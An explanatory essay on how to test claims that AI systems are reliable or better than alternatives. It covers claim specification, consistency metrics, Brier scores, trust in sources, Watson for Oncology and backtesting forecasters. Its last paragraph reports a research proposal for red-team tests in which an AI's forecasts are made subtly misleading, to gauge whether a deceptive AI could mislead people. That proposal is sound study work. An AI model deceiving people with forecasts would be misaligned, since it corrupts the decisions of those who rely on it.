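# Testing claims that an AI system is reliable or better than the alternatives

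## What a claim about an AI system says and how it is scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read medical scans, write software, drive cars and assign probabilities to election outcomes. The people who build, sell or study these systems make claims about how well they perform. Most claim either that a system is reliable or that it beats some alternative, such as a doctor, a professional forecaster, a human driver or an older program. Hospitals, employers and regulators rely partly on such claims when they decide what to buy and what to allow. Practitioners of evaluation, the field that tests these claims, borrow from clinical trials, weather forecasting, safety engineering and educational testing, and they disagree about which kinds of evidence deserve the most weight. They can only have that debate once the claim is stated in a form that evidence could contradict and the parties agree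 on how to score it.

### The six parts of a claim

Suppose a vendor advertises eye-screening software as "more accurate than doctors". No test could refute this claim as worded, because the vendor can always reply that the tester picked the wrong doctors, the wrong patients or last year's software. Specifying six parts of the claim rules out those replies. The invented product below screens for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Doctors call a case "referable" when it is serious enough to send the patient to a specialist.

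| Part of the claim | The screening example |
|---|---|
| System version and settings | Release 4.2, at the alarm threshold the vendor ships |
| Task | Decide from a photograph of the retina whether a patient has referable diabetic retinopathy |
| Population of cases | Adults with diabetes who attend ordinary primary-care clinics |
| Outcome measure | Share of diseased patients the software flags, at no higher rate of false alarms than the comparator, with a specialist panel's diagnosis as the truth |
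| Comparator | Family doctors who read the same photographs |
| Conditions of use | Clinic staff take the photographs with the clinic's own camera, and nobody checks the software's decision |

A study could now show the claim to be false. The claim is also much narrower than the slogan, since it does not cover glaucoma, hospital specialists or pictures taken with a phone. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that when the evidence is about detecting referable diabetic retinopathy from retinal photographs, a regulator should permit reliance on the system only for that task.

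High accuracy can be misleading, so the outcome measure needs careful thought. If 5 patients in 100 have a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is 95% accurate but misses every patient who has it. A measure can also stop tracking what people care about. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI help can raise a score by making writing more fluent or longer, without improving the skill the score is meant to measure.

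A tester who settles the six parts of a claim after seeing the results can choose the version that came out true. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore asks evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and what they are leaving out. It also asks them to design a protocol that matches real use as closely as is practical and covers the test items, the prompt wording, and how they query the model and grade its output.

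A claim about an AI system can fail because it covers too wide a population of cases. The company Workado sold a detector that was supposed to tell AI-written text from human writing. According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, Workado claimed over 98 percent accuracy "across all types of text" from generative AI programs. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the underlying model's training suited it only to academic writing. The FTC's complaint cited independent testing that put accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing at random between two options. The final order barred Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.

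### Capability, reliability and superiority

Capability is what a system can do at its best. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds across repeated runs and varied cases. Superiority is doing better than a specified alternative on a specified measure. Advertising tends to conflate the three, though evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, often give different answers to the same request, so evaluators run each task several times. If a system succeeds in 70% of runs and the runs are independent, it has about a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs (1 − 0.3⁵) and about a 17% chance of succeeding in all five (0.7⁵). A vendor could truthfully report either figure. Researchers call the first, which measures capability, pass@k and the second, which measures reliability, pass^k, where k is the number of runs.

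Which figure a buyer should care about depends on what happens to the failed attempts. A programmer can discard them if automatic tests pick out the working version. An AI agent (a system that carries out a task through a series of actions) has no such chance if it issues refunds unattended. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable as an autonomous system.

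Real runs are rarely independent, however, because some tasks are harder for a given system than others. The research organisation METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human, and rates AI agents by the length at which they succeed half the time and, separately, the length at which they succeed 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

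Suppose "sometimes" means half the time. The agent's average over single runs is then 50%. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, five attempts would bring at least one success on 97% of tasks and five straight successes on 3%. With the uneven pattern, the figures are 66% and 34%. Extra attempts therefore help less than the coin-toss calculation implies, but the agent is dependable on a block of tasks, which is useful to anyone who can identify those tasks in advance.

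Rabanser and colleagues turn this into a measure of consistency. For each task they take the success rate p over repeated runs, compute (2p − 1)², and average the results across tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. A system with a 70% chance of solving each task scores 0.16, while one that always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, although both are 70% accurate.

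The experimenters ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), one covering general research and file work and the other simulated customer service. All the models had low consistency, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Many models also did worse when the experimenters reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Smaller models frequently matched or beat larger ones on consistency, so a more capable model is not always more consistent. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, so the size of the gap between solving a task once and solving it repeatedly may have changed.

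A claim that a system is better than the alternatives needs its own test, because a system can outperform its rivals and still fall short of what a job requires. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its index of AI capabilities. A comparison with people also depends on how well those people know the work. The human times behind METR's ratings come mostly from skilled professionals who were new to the material, so a "two-hour task" takes a newcomer two hours and probably takes someone who already knows the project less time.

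### Scoring probabilities

Many systems give a probability where a person might give a yes or a no. A forecast of 70% is hard to call right or wrong after a single event, so evaluators score forecasts in bulk. The usual tool is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For each event, take the probability p that the forecaster gave, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the difference. The score is the average over all N events:

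Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25, which *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) treats as the score of an uninformed forecast.

Here are two forecasters on three events:

| Event | Outcome | A's forecast | A's squared error | B's forecast | B's squared error |
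|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes (1) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Yes (1) | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 3 | No (0) | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.097 | | 0.127 |

B was closer than A on two of the three events but has the worse score, because its penalty on the third event was 0.36, more than A's penalties on all three combined.

Because the error is squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating an honest probability. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and writes 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21. Rounding up to 1.0 to look decisive worsens the expected score to 0.30.

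Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because some questions are easier to score well on. If events happen with frequency b, a forecaster who knows only that frequency and always answers b can expect a score of b(1 − b). That score is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about rare events and 50 about coin tosses. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses, and its average Brier score is 0.125. Another has no skill on rare events but cuts the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.1. The second has the better score, since lower is better, but a reader worried about rare disasters would want the first. A Brier score of 0.1 therefore means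 little unless the reader knows what the questions were and how a comparator scored on them.

Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is well calibrated if things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for the other probabilities it gives. This matters to anyone who has to act on those probabilities, but a forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little.

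Paleka and colleagues use the election of a pope to show that a perfectly calibrated forecast can be uninformative. One of 100 cardinals will win. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between the candidates. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecast is more useful but less well calibrated, since one in five of the "10%" candidates won. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is only slightly better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

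### How sure a score is

Three events are far too few to rank forecasters A and B. If the third event had gone the other way, A would have scored 0.23 and B 0.06. Every test uses a limited sample of cases, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score.

A 95% confidence interval is a range that shows how much the score might vary. The tester calculates it from the sample, using a method that would produce a range containing the true value about 95% of the time if the test were repeated many times. If a system succeeds on 70 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, the interval runs from roughly 61% to 79%. With 700 successes in 1,000 tasks, it narrows to roughly 67% to 73%.

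The "true value" depends on what is being estimated. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is larger because the choice of benchmark questions adds chance variation. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when it is uncertain which is better on similar questions in general. Most claims that reach the public are about accuracy on the wider population.

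Intervals can be very wide even in careful work. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and the model was close to the limit of what the test could measure, so METR could barely distinguish a strong system from a much stronger one.

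An interval of this kind accounts only for chance variation in which examples were drawn. If Workado had tested its detector on ten thousand academic essays, it would have had a narrow interval around the detector's accuracy on academic essays but no information about its accuracy on blog posts.

### Four grounds for belief

A testable claim with a scoring method still needs a source of evidence. People who accept a claim about an AI system generally do so on one or more of four grounds.

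Trust in the source means accepting a claim because of who makes it. The believer observes the source's expertise, incentives and track record, meaning the scored history of its past claims, but not the system's behaviour. Karger and colleagues note that developers have financial reasons to exaggerate their systems' accuracy on benchmarks.

Retrodiction means predicting something about the past that the predictor does not know and that can be checked against records. Its common form for forecasting systems is the backtest, in which the tester limits the system to information from before a past date and scores it on what happened next. The tester can compare predictions with real outcomes, often within hours, but cannot directly see whether later information reached the system or how well it will predict future events.

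In a controlled intervention, the experimenter changes one thing, such as access to an AI system, and keeps everything else equal, usually by assigning people at random. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. Such an experiment measures the effect of the change only for the people, task and system versions tested.

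A prospective forecast is a prediction recorded before the outcome is known and scored afterwards. ForecastBench, a public contest for AI forecasters built by Karger and colleagues, uses only questions that had no known answer when the forecasts were submitted. The score shows how well the stated probabilities matched events, but not why a forecast succeeded. Some of ForecastBench's questions take ten years to resolve, and their answers remain unknown until then.

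## The case for trusting the source

A hospital manager who reads that a new system beats radiologists usually cannot inspect the model, obtain the scans or judge the statistics, but can ask who made the claim and who endorsed it. The strongest defence of relying on sources in this way starts from the fact that people could believe very little without it. Many philosophers have still treated it as second-rate, because they hold that a rational person thinks independently.

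### Why deference can be rational

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) lists beliefs that Hardwig holds without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Hardwig could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Hardwig proposes that a layperson's belief is rational if the layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it, even if the layperson could not do the research, assess it or understand it. Otherwise, Hardwig argues, we would have to say that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members' beliefs become.

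Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after another 50 person-years of work on the equipment. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues reached a given number. If nobody may rely on work they have not checked, then not even the paper's authors knew its result.

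Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are good. But Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can examine the argument itself. They also apply to much of what the public hears about AI, since a company describing its own product has a stake in the outcome.

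### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Hardwig concedes that laypeople may be stuck when the best experts disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman was more hopeful. In *Experts* (2001), he identifies five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between disagreeing experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

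Novices have trouble judging experts by their arguments because they usually cannot check the premises. They can sometimes notice, though, that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman counts this as an indirect sign of expertise, but warns that quick, smooth answers may only show good coaching.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they copy one another. Suppose an expert would endorse a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. A novice who starts out 50% confident in a claim should move to 67% after one endorsement, and to 80% after a second from an expert who judged the claim independently. If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, the novice should stay at 67%. Similarly, ten news sites that repeat a company's press release provide no more evidence for its claims than the release alone.

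Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award them certify that the holder has mastered what they themselves believe and do. Credentials, like agreement, can therefore reflect a bias shared by a whole field.

On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Among studies with non-profit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of this gap could arise because companies pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well. Either way, a favourable conclusion is weaker evidence when it comes from a company-sponsored study than from one with a non-profit sponsor.

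Goldman suggests that track records may be the best of his five sources of evidence for judging experts. He argues that novices can use them, even though judging an expert's past answers appears to require expertise, because a question that is hard now can be easy later. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. Likewise, someone who could not have repaired an air conditioner can tell whether the repair worked. A long run of such successes is unlikely to be luck, particularly when each question had many possible answers.

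A track record is empirical evidence, because someone has to write down the source's claims, find out what happened and count the successes. The other kinds of evidence can then rely on it, since experts with good records can train others and vouch for them. Unlike a direct test, a track record concerns the source's earlier claims rather than the system now on offer.

A source's status is a poor substitute for its track record. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. If that is right, a title or a famous employer is weak evidence of accuracy in fields where nobody tracks how often experts are right.

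### Trusting the process behind a computation

A human expert can usually give reasons for a conclusion. With many AI systems, nobody, including the developers, can follow all the steps that led to an output. The philosopher Paul Humphreys named this problem epistemic opacity. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) address it for computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for a person to check.

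Their answer, computational reliabilism, adapts an older theory of Goldman's. In that theory a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek apply this to computing: a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The researcher does not have to trace the steps, but does need reasons for thinking the simulation reliable. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such reasons:

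- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it. Validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness.** Different models give the same result. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, built in different ways, agreed closely on when it would peak, though one had 5% to 10% more of the population affected.
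- **A history of successes and failures.** Programmers keep the techniques that have worked and drop those that have not.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether the results are plausible.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge rather weak support by itself, because it can be idiosyncratic, and they consider verification and validation stronger. They make an exception for fields such as climate science, where there is too little data for thorough validation and expertise has to count for more. Computational reliabilism is therefore only partly a defence of trusting the source. It lets people believe an output they cannot trace, but much of the support for that belief comes from checks on the system.

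The theory also considers factors that a test score leaves out. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning and discusses a 2016 program that sorted about 1,850 identity photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". The program scored about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the two groups and 0.5 means guessing. When its makers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original program had found a real pattern in the photos. Durán still judges it unreliable because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects that status to the shape of a face.

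This is a good reason to ask how a system was made as well as how it scored. It is a weaker reason to rely on reputation, since this program's makers were computer scientists who had taken several precautions against error. A test on photos from other places and sources might also have exposed the problem, and Durán doubts the program would have stayed as accurate on a larger and more diverse set.

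Critics of reliabilism ask which process has to be reliable. *Complexly Based Beliefs* describes this as the generality problem: any belief comes from a process that fits many descriptions, and there is no agreed rule for choosing among them. The same diagnosis might be described as a certain program's output, its output for a patient over 80, or its output from a blurred photograph, and the program's reliability could differ for each. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) applies a similar objection to disagreements between doctors and AI systems. Which of the two is more reliable, and so which one to follow, can depend on the level at which one compares them. A program might do better than a doctor across all patients but worse on those with a rare condition.

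Humphreys objects that reliabilism counts errors without considering how serious they are. If a face-matching program is nearly always right but once places an innocent person at a crime scene, Humphreys thinks that error can be enough to stop regarding it as reliable. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) accepts that this is a serious challenge. Durán traces such errors to inadequate, incorrect or missing grounds for trust, and sets out conditions for suspending or revising trust in the system. This helps to explain a failure afterwards, but a buyer has to spot the problem with those grounds in advance.

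In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) questions whether the merits of the people and methods behind a system carry over to its outputs. A laboratory with a good reputation can still build a bad model. Alvarado also argues that a system's internal features are indispensable to its reliability, which would limit how much anyone can learn from the practices around it alone.

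### Can the system itself be an authority?

The sources discussed so far have been people or organisations, but some researchers have recently asked whether people should defer to an AI system itself, as a patient defers to a doctor. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some systems could qualify as authorities if authority depends on being better at reaching the truth, rather than on having beliefs or intending to communicate.

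The argument for complete deference rests on the track record. Suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a doctor is right on 80, with no case on which both are wrong. They disagree on 30 cases, and the system is right on 20 of those. A doctor who always follows the system gets 90 cases right, while one who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin can expect to get 85. On these figures, doctors who give some weight to their own opinion do worse than those who always defer, unless they can tell which disagreements the system got wrong. A doctor who could always tell would get all 100 right.

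Lange rejects complete deference because that last possibility is real. The doctor may know something that the system never took into account, and an opaque system with an excellent record makes it easy to assume that it has considered everything. Lange would have users defer by default to a system of proven reliability, but hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
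- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has relevant information that the system probably did not consider.

Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for an authority, though some narrow medical-imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation.

A human-AI team's record can also be a reason to trust it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat a history of the team doing better than either member alone as one indication that its predictions deserve belief. But they point out that a team can beat both of its members and still be bad at the task, and that nobody can calculate whether it beat them until the right answers are known.

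People may defer for much worse reasons. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that trust in calculators and measuring instruments depends on their design and calibration. By contrast, it argues, chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a chatbot displays, encourages users to see the system as human-like and superior, and to defer to it. Goldman's warning about smooth talkers therefore applies to machines too, and an impressive explanation does not replace a record of correct answers.

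### What an announcement is worth

Hardwig held that an expert's word can give a layperson a good reason to believe something without being evidence that it is true. Bayesian reasoning, a method of updating beliefs by the rules of probability, does not separate good reasons to believe a claim from evidence that it is true. An announcement is evidence for a claim if the source would be more likely to make the announcement when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is.

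Suppose a developer's reputation leads a buyer to think there is a 70% chance that its new system beats radiologists. The developer would announce success with probability 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false, perhaps because it ran a flattering test or has investors to please. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6. After the announcement, the buyer's belief should be:

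(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.665 / 0.845 ≈ 79%

Suppose the buyer hears about a blind test instead, in which the developer had not seen the cases and the graders did not know which answers came from the system. The system would pass with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.05 if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 18. A pass raises the probability that the claim is true from the same 70% to 98%.

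The table adds the opposite results and a more sceptical buyer, who starts at 30%.

| What the buyer learns | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Belief, starting from 70% | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer announces success | 0.95 | 0.6 | 79% | 40% |
| Developer announces nothing | 0.05 | 0.4 | 23% | 5% |
| System passes the blind test | 0.9 | 0.05 | 98% | 89% |
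| System fails the blind test | 0.1 | 0.95 | 20% | 4% |

The two buyers disagree almost as much after the announcement as before. The test brings them close to agreement, which matters when a vendor has to persuade people who do not already trust it. Silence is much more informative than the announcement, because a developer with a real success would almost certainly mention it.

Matching one pass on the blind test would take at least seven independent announcements of this strength. Endorsements from partners and customers are rarely independent, since many rely on the developer's own figures.

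### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson computer became famous in 2011, when it beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM later worked with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to develop Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients. The product therefore had the backing of a celebrated technology company and a leading cancer hospital.

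According to Durán's *Beyond transparency*, IBM presented the system as more objective and accurate than oncologists, but later reports found many of its claims inflated. At hospitals in South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of the system's outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement.

Durán says the system gave accurate results in the United States but thinks it may have been reliable only there. That is plausible, because the right treatment can depend on which drugs a country approves and pays for, and on what kinds of patients its hospitals treat. Memorial Sloan Kettering earned its reputation by treating its own patients, so that reputation did not guarantee that advice modelled on its practice would suit a hospital in Copenhagen or Seoul.

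The mismatch does not prove that Watson was wrong, since the local doctors could have been. But if Watson had agreed with the doctors in every case, it would only have been as accurate as they were. IBM claimed it was better, and to support that claim, someone had to find out which side was right when they disagreed, for example by following what happened to patients. Winning a quiz show had no bearing on that question. Before buying the system, a hospital could at least have run it on its own past patients to see how often and why its advice differed from what doctors there had done.

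### When reputation is good evidence

A defender of trusting the source can accept all of this. The announcement in the example was weak evidence because the developer would have announced success 60% of the time even if its claim were false. If that figure were 20%, the announcement would raise belief in the claim from 70% to 92%. If it were 5%, belief would rise to 98%, as it did after the blind test. Some sources deserve that much trust, and three conditions help to identify them.

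One reason to trust a source is that someone has checked its past claims and found most of them correct. If 19 of a developer's last 20 claims held up, a buyer has a reason other than the developer's fame to believe the next one. Twenty claims is still a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate is wide, from about 76% to 99%. The count must also include every claim the developer made, because a developer who chooses which claims to count can leave out the failures.

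The source must also have something to lose if it is wrong. The US Federal Trade Commission's order against Workado, which overstated the accuracy of its AI-text detector, made unsupported claims riskier for that company. A penalty only deters a source that expects to be found out, so a precise claim that customers can check deserves more trust than a vague one. Independent evaluators and regulators can be more credible than vendors partly because they gain less when a system is wrongly judged a success. A vendor is also more credible when its claim goes against its own interests, as when it reports that its new model performs worse than the old one.

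Finally, the new task has to resemble the old ones. The European rocket Ariane 5 used guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked. As Durán recounts in the defence of reliabilism, Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the software to store. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. A developer whose last ten systems for reading chest X-rays performed as promised has earned some trust in its claims about an eleventh, but much less in its claims about a chatbot that advises patients on treatment.

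## The case for testing on past events

A new system has no track record, but a tester can build one through retrodiction, which means asking the system about past events whose outcomes it does not know. The system has to commit to an answer before seeing the outcome, unlike someone who explains a known event afterwards, though philosophers dispute how much that order matters. Retrodiction's practical appeal is that it can yield thousands of scored predictions about real events without anyone waiting for those events to happen.

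### Two forms of retrodiction

One way to test a system on past events is to have it forecast an event using only what people knew beforehand. Weather centres do this routinely. They give a forecasting model the observations from, say, a day in 2005, run it forward and compare the result with the weather that followed. Meteorologists call this a hindcast and use the errors to correct today's forecasts. In finance and AI, it is usually called a backtest. The outcome is already public, so the tester has to keep it from the system. This is fairly easy with a traditional weather model, which calculates from physical equations, but much harder with a language model, whose training data may include the outcome.

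The other form is to predict what unopened records will show. A historian who knows a government's public statements might predict what the minutes of a secret meeting contain. The predictors haven't seen the answer, so testers have less to hide from them. But they may never learn whether they were right, because the minutes may be lost or stay secret.

### Tournaments on newly opened archives

*Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that historians often make such predictions without saying so. One historian concluded, without direct evidence, that the dispute over Britain's First World War debts to the United States effectively ended in 1940. This amounted to a guess about what the missing evidence would show. Later archival finds contradicted it. The debts caused diplomatic tension for decades and remain unpaid.

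Gill and colleagues, who include the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, want historians to state these guesses explicitly and say how confident they are in each. A historian could list predictions at the end of an article or publish them before visiting an archive. Other researchers could search old books for claims that new evidence can settle.

Their most ambitious proposal is the retrodiction tournament, modelled on Tetlock's forecasting tournaments of the 1980s and 1990s, which gathered nearly 30,000 expert forecasts. The organisers collect recently released documents that the participants have not seen. They describe the context of each document and ask what it will show, either as an open question or with a few options. They record each answer with its reasoning and confidence, then score it against the document. Many historians and non-experts can answer the same questions, so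 a tournament supports broader conclusions than a check on one scholar's book.

Some critics will say that history is too irregular to predict, or that skill on one episode will not carry over to another. Gill and colleagues answer that nobody knows until someone tests it, and that forecasting research has found some people to be consistently more accurate than others. Another objection is that historians already revise their work when new evidence appears, but they reply that such revisions are rare and selective, so many wrong guesses go unexamined. Both replies are good reasons to hold a tournament, but they don't show that anyone would do well in one. Gill and colleagues warn against expecting high accuracy, citing a study in which social scientists predicted trends such as depression and polarisation during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic no better than average Americans did.

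The proposal is about human scholars, but AI systems could enter too. The text of a newly released file is very unlikely to be in a model's training data, although a memoir or a leak may have revealed its contents. Organisers would have to act before the documents went online and entered the training data of later models. Governments also choose what to release, so a system that predicts the released files well may do worse on those that remain secret.

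### A backtest in six steps

Most tests of AI on past events are backtests. A recent example, *NoLBERT Calls It* (Vatsal, 2026), uses contracts from the prediction market Kalshi. Each contract pays a dollar if a company's executives say a particular word on their next earnings call, where they discuss results with investors. A price of 60 cents therefore implies a probability of roughly 60%.

1. Fix the as-of date. The tester picks a moment and treats everything after it as unknown. For the comparison with the market, Vatsal used a point one week before each call.
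2. Freeze the system. The tester chooses a version whose training data end before the as-of date and stops adjusting it. Vatsal's language model learned from text published between 1976 and 1995, then from earnings calls up to 2023. The test calls took place in 2025 and 2026.
3. Restrict its information. The system may see only what existed on the as-of date. Vatsal's received the company's two previous calls and the history of how often the word had come up.
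4. Choose the questions. The tester needs a rule for including questions that does not depend on how they turned out. People who write questions afterwards tend to pick events that proved important. Vatsal used 70,231 contracts that Kalshi had already offered for sale.
5. Score the forecasts. Vatsal used the Brier score.
6. Compare them with a forecast made at the time. Here that was the Kalshi price a week before the call.

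Combining the model's forecast with the market price gave a Brier score 2.3% lower (better) than the price alone, for example about 0.147 instead of 0.150. The gain is small, but Vatsal found that trading on the disagreements between the model and the price would have earned 5.4 cents per contract after fees, against 0.3 cents for the same trading rule applied to the price alone. This advantage had disappeared by the hour of the call. The results support the claim that, a week ahead, the model's forecast contained information missing from the market price. They do not show that the model beats the market on its own or has any advantage on the day of the call.

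Freezing is the hardest step to do with a modern chatbot. The convenient method, telling the latest model to use only what people knew before January 2023, does not seem to work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models told to ignore what they knew with models that really did not know the outcome, and none of the instructions it tested made a model set aside its knowledge.

*Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (Engelberg, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives. One is to train a model only on text from before the period in question. The other is to have a language model remove names and other identifying details from the text until the system being tested cannot connect a news story with what it remembers about the company. Removing these details lets testers use a stronger, more recent model, but it also takes away information that a real forecaster would have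 had. Later information can still get through, and measuring how much is a large subject in itself.

### Speed, sample size, rare events and long horizons

Defenders of backtesting first point to its speed. A live test of forecasts about next year's elections takes a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the system. A backtest can give results the same day, and the tester can repeat it with the same questions on every new version.

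Large samples matter because the differences between good forecasters are often small. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. With 100 independent questions, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.02 to 0.04, which is too wide to tell who is better. With 10,000 questions, it runs from about 0.007 to 0.013. Few live tests could collect that many outcomes quickly, but historical records contain far more.

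A test on past events can also include more disasters than a year of live testing. If a banking crisis begins in a given country in 2% of years, a one-year live test covering 50 countries will include one on average. Fifty years of records for the same countries should contain about 50. Those crises provide less evidence than 50 independent cases would, because banking crises spread across borders, but still far more than a single crisis. A long record also covers different economic conditions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this point about training, saying that a forecasting model trained only on a short recent period may learn that period's peculiarities and fail in a downturn.

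The case for testing on past events is strongest for long-range forecasts. If someone uses future events to test whether an AI system can forecast ten years ahead, a test started in December 2026 will not produce results until December 2036, when the system will be obsolete. A system with no information from after 2010 could make forecasts for 2020, and the tester could score them the same day.

### Past-casting as a laboratory

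In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden extends the argument about long horizons by proposing to use models that have seen no recent data to study which kinds of reasoning lead to accurate long-range forecasts. Finnveden calls setting up such tests "past-casting".

The argument depends on how much feedback is available at each horizon. For predictions about the next day's news, developers can generate so many questions and answers that a model can learn useful habits from the outcomes alone, including habits nobody can put into words. For events one to twelve months away, Finnveden expects too few outcomes for that, but enough to compare methods of reasoning. Beyond a year, outcomes will arrive too late to train on, so people will have to judge the AI's reasoning instead, and they will need evidence about which reasoning deserves approval.

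A model with an old training cutoff could provide that evidence. A researcher might take a model that knows nothing after 1990 and ask it a thousand questions about the following 20 years. Some copies would argue from historical analogies, while others would start from how often similar events had happened before. Comparing their scores would show which method worked better. Nobody can run this test on people, because they already know how the Cold War ended. Finnveden wants lessons that people can understand, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work poorly", because these are more likely to apply to new problems than a very long prompt that works for no clear reason.

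Finnveden also proposes hostile tests on medium-range forecasts. A team would make an AI's advice as subtly misleading as possible, and researchers would see whether the people receiving it noticed. If those people accepted terrible forecasts, a deceptive AI could probably also mislead people with forecasts about the more distant future, which nobody can check in time.

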